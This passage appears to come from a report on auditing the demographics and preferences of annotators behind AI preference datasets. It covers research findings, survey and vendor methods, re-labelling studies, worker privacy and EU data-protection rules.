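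In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested both situations. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 Americans had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict each rating from the text alone, the text plus the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or the text plus the annotator's ID.

When the training data included other ratings by the same annotators, using demographics improved the model's predictions somewhat, and using annotator IDs improved them much more. Using both was no better than using the IDs alone. For annotators who weren't in the training data, demographics made almost no difference.

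In the first test, including demographics helped most for annotators whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data. It did not consistently help for people with common combinations. The model had apparently used the unique combinations as substitutes for IDs and learned little about how, say, older women tend to rate offensiveness.

Other researchers have had more success with demographics. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics improved predictions of individual ratings and annotator IDs made them worse. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reports that combinations of traits substantially help explain how people annotate, even though single traits had not helped in the 2023 toxicity study. But a detailed combination can identify an individual, so these gains help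 an auditor only if they hold for new annotators.

### Studies that find group differences

Many studies nevertheless find that groups differ on average. For example, Pei and Jurgens found links between annotators' backgrounds and their ratings on several tasks in POPQUORN, a dataset they published in 2023 with detailed information about its annotators. *Beyond Demographics* uses POPQUORN's offensiveness and politeness ratings as two of its five datasets, so much the same data provided evidence both that groups differ and that demographics help little in predicting individuals' ratings.

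Agis Lerner and colleagues asked 1,000 people on Mechanical Turk and Prolific about fairness in content moderation. Each person saw 20 pairs of similar, often toxic comments that mentioned different groups, such as two religions, and said whether it would be unfair to delete only one comment in a pair. Age, politics and education were significantly related to people's own opinions, but gender, race and LGBTQ+ identity were not.

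The significant differences were modest. The odds of accepting different treatment were 0.79 times as high for people with only a high-school education as for graduates. If 30% of graduates accepted it for a given pair, about 25% of people with only a high-school education would. The researchers chose pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the differences might be smaller on ordinary comments.

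In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used Community Alignment data to test whether the effect of a chatbot reply's features on people's choices between replies varied by demographic group. Annotators in different countries differed in how they responded to traditional, cautious advice and to an emphasis on environmental sustainability, among other things. Women and men differed on whether they preferred prose to lists and in how they responded to advice about relaxation and well-being.

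These results have three limitations. The researchers report how statistically significant the differences are but not how large. Their test doesn't appear to account for each annotator making many comparisons, which could make differences look more certain than they are. They also used only English prompts, so the results for France, Italy and Brazil leave out people's conversations in their own languages.

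Zhang and colleagues avoided the language problem in a separate survey of 15,000 people by translating the prompts and replies. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and picked one of four replies to each. The researchers scored the choices on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from security to self-expression. In all five countries, substantial numbers of people fell into each of the four combinations, so knowing that annotators are Brazilian still leaves much unknown about their values.

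### How both findings can be true

Suppose two equally large groups rate a reply on a scale from 0 to 100. Their averages are 50 and 55, and the standard deviation within each group, a measure of how far ratings typically are from the group's average, is 20 points. With 500 people from each group, the five-point difference is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

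But a random member of the higher-rating group would give a higher rating than a random member of the other group only about 57% of the time. Knowing somebody's group would reduce the typical error in guessing their rating from 20.2 points to 20.0. A large sample can establish a small difference between averages, but it can't make the members of a group more alike. (Treating the average as a guide to each member would be the ecological fallacy.)

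*PluriHarms* (2026), a study of how harmful people consider various prompts, shows the same pattern in real data. Ten of 13 demographic and psychological traits significantly predicted the ratings, but the traits together explained only 2.3% of the variance. Allowing for combinations of traits raised this to 6.9%.

Those percentages understate how much traits matter to disagreement, because most of the variance came from differences in how harmful the prompts were, which no fact about an annotator could explain. If differences between prompts made up 80% of the variance, for example, 2.3% of the total would be 11.5% of the remaining variance.

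*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variance in whether people labelled them sexist. Yet annotators from Africa had 0.06 times the odds of the comparison group of calling a tweet sexist. Gender and age made no significant difference, although an auditor might have expected gender to matter most.

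Small average differences between groups can also matter when opinion is closely divided. Suppose 54% of group A and 48% of group B prefer a certain reply. If the groups are equally large, 51% of people prefer it. If group A makes only 20% of the judgments, the figure in the dataset falls to 49.2%, which reverses the majority. If 80% of one group and 74% of the other preferred the reply, no change in composition could reverse the majority.

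An auditor should look most closely at demographic composition on topics where groups' judgments are likely to differ. Orlikowski and colleagues cite evidence that LGBTQ annotators tend to find homophobic content more toxic than others do. Such a difference could be large on a few hundred prompts but too small to notice in an average over 100,000.

### People who disagree with themselves

Demographics can't predict an annotator's judgment if it would have been different the next day. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often answer without a settled opinion. One PRISM participant gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to the same exchange, a "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply.

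The researchers also compared how 100 people in the PluriHarms data rated three pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair made much the same request in different words. In 17% of 281 cases, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some annotators may have seen real differences between them.

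To find the least consistent annotators, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated:

inconsistency = (variance of a person's ratings within a theme) / (expected variance of as many of that person's ratings picked at random)

A value near 1 means the person's ratings varied as much within the theme as across all themes. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average. The paper reports that for 18.6% of prompts, filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed whether a majority considered the prompt harmful.

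The 18.6% figure may be too high. The researchers simulated panels of five annotators and compared their majority verdicts with those of panels drawn from all annotators. The verdict changed for 17 prompts when the panels included only the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when they included only the less consistent half. If the 18.6% combines both counts, removing the less consistent half changed the verdict for only about 11% of prompts.

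The measure may also not capture inconsistency. An annotator who rates a request for a crisis hotline as harmless and a request for methods of self-harm as very harmful has a higher variance within that theme than one who rates everything about self-harm as dangerous. Removing "inconsistent" annotators could therefore remove people who make finer distinctions, which might also explain why the removed annotators gave lower ratings on average.

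Whatever the measure captures, age, gender, race, education, income and politics explained little or none of its variation among the 97 annotators analyzed, though a sample this small can't rule out weak effects. An auditor who knew the annotators' exact demographic composition would still not know how many of their judgments were stable.

Some individual variation reflects lasting habits of judgment rather than noise. In the 2025 study by Orlikowski and colleagues, annotator IDs greatly improved predictions, which would have been impossible without such habits. These habits weren't closely related to the four demographic traits.

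### Why representative annotators may not be enough

Annotators with typical and stable views can still produce a model that serves the population badly, partly because they can choose only among the replies they see. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four replies at a time from 21 models in the usual way, at least one of the four expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average. This rose to 60% when they asked for four replies with diverse values.

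They then tested how much the variety of replies matters for training. GPT-4o stood in for a group of annotators who all agreed, always choosing the reply that better expressed a given value. With PRISM's original replies, several standard training methods barely moved a model toward that value. With more varied replies, the fine-tuned models expressed it better than the original model in about 70–90% of comparisons. A model might therefore fail to learn traditional values from a dataset even if every annotator held them.

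Another reason is that standard training optimizes for one answer that scores well overall. If 55% of people prefer a reply, training pushes the model toward it for everyone, including the other 45%. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* reports that in situations where people split about evenly between two actions, a model asked the same question repeatedly recommended the same action more than 91% of the time, on average across 25 models. Models from ten different families also agreed with one another at least 83% of the time.

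The researchers' results show that a model can give nearly everyone the same recommendation on questions that divide people. A demographic count of its annotators would not reveal this. However, the researchers had told the models to commit to one action, so in ordinary use some would have described both options. They also don't argue that a chatbot should give each piece of advice as often as people favour it.

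The link between a group's presence in the data and a model's ability to predict that group can be surprisingly weak. Agis Lerner and colleagues trained separate models on the fairness judgments of different groups and measured their balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 50%:

| Model trained on | Women's judgments | Men's judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 62.0% | 60.7% |
| Men | 62.7% | 59.8% |

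The model trained on men predicted women's judgments slightly better than the model trained on women did, and vice versa, although the differences are within the margins of error. The model trained on White annotators also predicted non-White annotators' judgments better than the model trained on non-White annotators did (58.4% against 55.6%). Differences in the size of the groups' datasets may partly explain this. The annotators were also guessing what the average American would say, because the researchers had too few personal opinions to train on. Such guesses may differ less between groups than people's own views do.

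### Describing the preferences directly

An auditor who has the comparisons can skip demographics and ask what kinds of reply the annotators favoured. Movva and colleagues developed a way to do this without deciding in advance what to look for, and applied it to seven datasets. Its three steps are:

1. **Find how the replies differ.** The method turns each reply into an embedding and subtracts one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes complicated data with a few active features, then learns 32 recurring differences, of which about four apply to a typical pair.
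2. **Describe each difference.** A language model examines pairs in which a feature is strong and proposes a description, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep it only if the results correlate with the feature.
3. **Measure its effect on choices.** A regression estimates how the feature changes the chance that annotators prefer a reply.

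The regression is:

P(annotator prefers reply A) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is how much more strongly A shows the feature than B does, and ℓ is their difference in length, which the researchers include because people often prefer longer replies. The coefficient β measures the preference for the feature, γ measures the preference for length, and α is a constant. As in the reward model's formula, σ converts the total into a probability.

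The researchers then expressed each effect as a change in how often a reply wins:

| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
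| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

A developer who merged these datasets would be combining contradictory preferences. Chatbot Arena's voters tended to vote against refusals, often choosing toxic or sexual content instead, while the favoured replies in HH-RLHF were more likely to refuse violent or illegal requests. Informal replies did better on Reddit but worse in PRISM. These differences don't necessarily come from demographics, since people who chat for fun, seek advice on a forum or do paid work may want different things from a reply.

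The sustainability result shows how annotators' demographics could mislead an auditor about their preferences. An auditor who knew only that about 75% of Community Alignment's annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left might wrongly predict that they would favour environmental advice. Movva and colleagues found that this advice was often irrelevant. For example, someone who asked for elegant outfits for a formal event got a suggestion to rent or buy second-hand. The annotators probably rejected such answers because they were unhelpful, not because they opposed environmentalism, but a reward model could learn to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it.

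The method also separates annotators' preferences from the range of replies they could choose between. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's replies differed mainly in style and in whether the model engaged with the question, while Community Alignment's differed more in the ideas and values they expressed. Two identical groups of annotators would therefore have recorded different preferences in the two datasets.

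This kind of description identifies particular comparisons that a developer can change, which a demographic estimate does not. Movva and colleagues reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the altered data scored 46.2% on a safety test, compared with 8.9% for one trained on the original data and 25% for random guessing. The two models did about equally well on other tests.

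The descriptions are incomplete, and how much they miss depends on the dataset. The researchers compared predictions from the features with those of a reward model, using AUC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. On Chatbot Arena, the features scored 0.700 and the reward model 0.716. On HH-RLHF, they scored 0.587 and 0.789, so the features captured only 30% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The effects are also correlations, so something else about the replies could have caused the choices.

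Annotators in Community Alignment explained many of their choices, so the researchers could check the features against those explanations. In a sample of 5,000 comparisons, 60% of the explanations matched at least one feature active in that pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

The annotator IDs also let the researchers estimate how much individuals differed. Most annotators preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. A single figure for the dataset hides that minority, and so would an average for each age group or gender.

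Even a complete description of the annotators' choices wouldn't establish that the target population would choose the same way. Chatbot Arena's voters clearly disliked refusals, but to find out whether they were unusual, an auditor would need to know how a sample of the target population judged the same pairs.

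## Collecting the missing facts, and limits on inferring them

An auditor can find out how the target population judges the same pairs by asking a sample of it to judge them. The auditor can also ask the annotators for their age and background, which the earlier methods tried to infer, or ask the vendor, which may have records of both. An outside auditor usually needs help from the developer or its suppliers, since only they know who the annotators were.

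### Surveying the annotators again

The auditor writes a short questionnaire, and the developer, vendor or platform sends it to everyone who worked on the dataset. Every question should be optional and let people describe themselves in their own words, so that nobody has to choose a label that doesn't fit, as some of InstructGPT's contractors probably did. If each invitation carries the ID attached to that person's judgments, the auditor can calculate each group's share of the judgments as well as its share of the annotators. Replies to an anonymous survey can't be linked to judgments, but more people may answer one, especially if they worry about their employer seeing the replies.

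Paying 300 annotators to spend five minutes each answering demographic questions would cost $375 at $15 an hour, the median wage in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey of American data workers. Finding them may cost more, because many data workers change jobs quickly and a vendor may have no working address for someone who left two years ago.

The main risk of bias comes from the people who don't reply. Suppose a vendor writes to 1,000 annotators, 300 answer, and 45% of those 300 are women. That makes 135 women. If none of the other 700 annotators are women, the true share is 13.5%, and if all of them are, it is 83.5%. With r as the share of annotators who answered and s as women's share of the answers, the limits are:

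lowest possible share = r × s

highest possible share = r × s + (1 − r)

The distance between the limits always equals the share of people who didn't answer, which is 70 points here. A survey of 10,000 annotators with 3,000 replies would leave a range just as wide. The usual margin of error, about five points either way in this example, covers only the chance error in a random sample of 300, not the error that comes from who chose to reply.

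OpenAI's survey of the InstructGPT contractors also leaves the team's composition uncertain. Nineteen of about 40 people answered, and four of those who did were Filipino, so Filipinos could have made up anywhere from 10% to 63% of the team.

The extremes are usually implausible, and an auditor can narrow the range by stating how different the missing people might be from those who answered. In the example, the true share of women would be 29% if women were twice as likely as men to answer, and 62% if men were twice as likely as women.

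A better option is for the vendor to pick 70 of the 700 non-respondents at random, then offer enough money and send enough reminders that they all reply. If 42 of them (60%) were women, the estimate for the whole workforce would be 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 60%, or 55.5%, with a margin of about eight points. Any refusals among the 70 would widen that margin.

To estimate composition by judgments, the survey should seek replies from the busiest annotators first. Replies from the 20 or so crowdworkers who supplied about 80% of the early HH-RLHF data would have narrowed the possible range for women's share of those judgments to about 20 percentage points.

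### Asking the vendor for totals

A vendor can count the people who worked on a project without contacting any of them. The auditor asks how many annotators were in each group and how many judgments they made, preferably by batch and country. The auditor also asks where the vendor got the information, because a form that workers filled in is better evidence than a manager's impression.

This should take little time once the vendor agrees, though its contract with the developer may forbid it. The vendor's records are most likely to cover what it needs for payroll or recruitment, such as country and age, and may omit ethnicity or education. A vendor that hires through staffing firms, as GlobalLogic does, may know little about part of its workforce. Vendors also have a commercial reason to look diverse. The auditor should therefore ask, for instance, what share of judgments came from people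 with no recorded gender, and calculate the same limits as for a survey. If that share is 20%, the range for women's share of judgments is 20 percentage points wide.

Complete and honest records would establish each demographic group's share of the annotators and of the judgments, but not whether the annotators' views match anyone else's. Counts for each group by batch would also provide the varying group shares that Goodman's regression needs.

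On a small team, even totals can reveal an individual's demographics. If a vendor reports 12 Muslims among 115 annotators in March and 11 among 114 in April, colleagues who know who left can work out that person's religion. Merging small groups reduces this risk but may hide the minorities the auditor most wants to find.

### Having other people judge the same items

If neither the developer nor the vendor will help, the auditor can recruit new annotators, record their backgrounds, and have them judge a sample of the dataset under the original instructions. Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) did this in *NLPositionality* with 300 items each from Social Chemistry, which contains judgments of how acceptable everyday actions are, and Dynahate, which contains text labelled as hate speech or not.

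The researchers used LabintheWild, a site where unpaid volunteers take part in experiments to learn about themselves. In return for rating items, people could see how their answers compared with an AI system's and with those of people like them. In a little over a year, 1,096 people from 87 countries contributed 16,299 ratings.

For each item, the researchers averaged the ratings from each demographic group. They then calculated the correlation between a group's averages and the dataset's original labels, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship:

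| Group | Social Chemistry | Dynahate |
|---|---|---|
| Lived longest in an English-speaking country | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Lived longest in Latin America | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Native English speakers | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Native speakers of other languages | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Women | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Men | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Aged 20–30 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Aged 30–40 | 0.66 | 0.48 |

The labels in both datasets also agreed closely with those of White and college-educated volunteers. Santy and colleagues note that these volunteers resemble the original annotators. Social Chemistry's annotators were largely White American women with a college education, and Dynahate's were mostly White British women who spoke English as a first language.

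#### Resemblance is not authorship

The correlations measure whose judgments the labels resemble. An auditor who used them to infer who made the labels would have been wrong about gender and age. Although women did most of the labelling for both datasets, women's and men's judgments matched the labels about equally well, and men's matched Dynahate's slightly better. Social Chemistry's annotators were mostly 30 to 39, but its labels best matched the judgments of people aged 20 to 30.

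The age result may have a dull explanation. Volunteers aged 20 to 30 gave about 14 ratings per Social Chemistry item, while those aged 30 to 40 gave about three. An average of three ratings contains more noise, and noise lowers a correlation. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings, where α is the reliability of a single one:

reliability = kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

The correlation is proportional to the square root of the reliability of a group's ratings. Agreement within each of the two age groups was about 0.5, and using that for α gives a reliability of 0.93 for the younger group's 14 ratings and 0.75 for the older group's three. If both groups had identical opinions, a correlation of 0.74 for the younger group would go with about 0.66 for the older one, which is what Santy and colleagues found.

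The same problem affects the comparison between English-speaking countries, which have about 28 ratings per Social Chemistry item, and Latin America, which has about one. The difference in the number of ratings alone could reduce 0.76 to roughly 0.55, so only part of the drop to 0.45 needs another explanation. An auditor can avoid this problem by collecting the same number of ratings per item from every group.

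Even with perfect measurements, a dataset can match the preferences of a group that didn't produce it. In the earlier example of a bank's chatbot, half the annotators were 55 or older but unusually fond of apps. If the bank's customers re-labelled the data, the results would show that it matches the tastes of those under 55. The auditor could rightly warn the bank that the dataset suits younger customers better, but would be wrong to conclude that young people made it.

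#### Using the method on preference data

In an audit of preference data, the new recruits would see the same prompts and pairs of replies as the original annotators and choose between the replies. Comparing the two sets of choices directly can establish how well the dataset represents a population's views, provided that the recruits are typical of that population. If ten people from each of five groups each judged 300 pairs, they would produce 15,000 judgments. At two minutes per judgment and $15 an hour, wages would be $7,500.

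Volunteers save that money but may be less typical. Santy and colleagues acknowledge that their participants needed internet access and chose to take part. The researchers also picked items likely to divide opinion, so their correlations don't describe the datasets as a whole. An auditor who wants an overall figure needs a random sample of pairs. Opinions may also have shifted if years have passed since the original annotators made their choices.

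The replies in the dataset limit what re-labelling can reveal. When 21 language models answered the prompts from Zhang and colleagues' survey of 15,000 people, their English replies matched only 41% of people's preferences. If an undocumented dataset contains only replies like these, re-labelling could miss real differences between groups. Detecting those differences would require new replies as well as new judges.

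### Guesses about identifiable workers

Annotators who agreed to compare chatbot answers for money did not agree to have their religion, ethnicity or politics inferred. Replacing names with codes gives limited protection, because the vendor may still be able to match each code to a person. If a list of these guesses reached an employer or a hostile government, the people on it could be harmed even if the guesses were wrong.

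Zaman and Garimella describe this as two separate harms, a loss of privacy for people who fit a model's stereotypes and a false profile for people who don't. Participants in their study of ChatGPT histories had consented to the research and received more than the local minimum wage. For 212 people in India, the researchers also tested guesses about religion, income, education and voting preference. They had asked about caste but left it out of those tests, partly because automated guesses could legitimize caste profiling.

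Wrong guesses can also mislead the developer. That study's model failed to identify anyone aged 45 or over, so a developer relying on it might spend money recruiting older annotators when it already had some, or dismiss an older worker's complaint as coming from outside the workforce. Quantification may correct a group's estimated share, but it doesn't correct the labels on individuals.

Some errors come from the categories themselves. Fabris and colleagues prefer people's own descriptions to labels assigned by outsiders, because assigning someone an identity can itself be harmful and fixed categories leave out people who don't fit them. The ChatGPT study recorded gender only as male or female. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 6% of data workers were genderqueer or nonbinary, and a classifier with only those two options would mislabel all of them.

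### What European law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Age, gender and nationality aren't special categories, but the GDPR's ordinary rules still cover them when they relate to an identifiable person.

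The prohibition can apply to inferences as well as to recorded facts. In case C-184/20, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether publishing the name of someone's partner online counts as processing special category data. Inside Privacy's *Special Category Data by Inference* explains that the court decided it does, because readers could deduce the person's sexual orientation from the name. The law firm Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* quotes the court's description of information revealed through "deduction or cross-referencing".

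The court took a similar view of Meta's tracking. It ruled that collecting data about people's visits to websites and apps and linking it to their social network accounts counts as special category processing if doing so can reveal such information (FRA, *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*).

Neither case involved annotators, but a classifier that infers an identifiable worker's religion from their prompts relies on the same kind of deduction. An auditor should therefore expect the prohibition to apply unless there is an exception, such as the worker's explicit consent. Researchers running a survey can ask for that consent at the start, but an auditor working from an old file often has no way to get it.

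Changes to EU data protection rules could affect datasets that identify annotators only by a code. White reported in October 2026, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that national governments wanted to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes. They still had to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

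#### The exception for detecting bias

The EU's AI Act has a separate, narrow exception that originally let providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities had urged lawmakers to allow such processing only where strictly necessary and within clear limits.

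A developer that wants to use Article 4a must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job effectively.
- The developer limits re-use and protects privacy with current methods, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality obligations, and the developer documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the sensitive data.
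- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary.

For systems that aren't high-risk, the bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. An unexplained preference for bullet points is unlikely to qualify. Article 4a also doesn't require these developers to look for bias.

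The first condition favours totals and re-labelling. If a vendor's counts would answer the question, a developer would struggle to argue that it had to guess each annotator's ethnicity. The fourth condition makes independent audits harder, because a developer relying on this permission can't give individual records to an outside researcher. The permission also doesn't clearly cover researchers who neither provide nor use the system they are studying. Those researchers would have to work from anonymous totals or find another legal basis.

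### Estimating groups without labelling anyone

Fabris and colleagues argue that quantification can avoid much of the harm to individuals. An auditor can estimate that women made 40% of the judgments without deciding whether any particular annotator is a woman. Some of the methods they tested classified individuals badly, so anyone who misused them to profile a worker would learn little. They also cite a survey in which most industry professionals said that tools for auditing fairness without individual demographics would be very useful.

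This protection depends on the method and the size of the group. Many quantification methods start with a guess or probability for each person, and somebody could save those individual results. An estimate that nearly everyone on a team of eight shares a religion also reveals a good deal about each member. A group estimate may still fall under the GDPR's prohibition, because the software has to process each person's text to reach the total.

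Quantification still needs a reference sample of labelled people, so somebody has to disclose the sensitive facts. An auditor could use volunteers from a dataset such as PRISM, but they may write differently from the annotators under audit. Fabris and colleagues mention an earlier proposal for people to give their details to a trusted third party. That organisation could survey the annotators and give the auditor only the totals or error rates.

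But if the third party can reach a random sample of annotators, the auditor may not need a classifier. In the earlier example of a workforce of 1,000, 40% of them women, a classifier calibrated on 200 labelled people gave a margin of 12 points. If 200 randomly chosen annotators all answered a survey, counting the women among them would give a margin of about six points.
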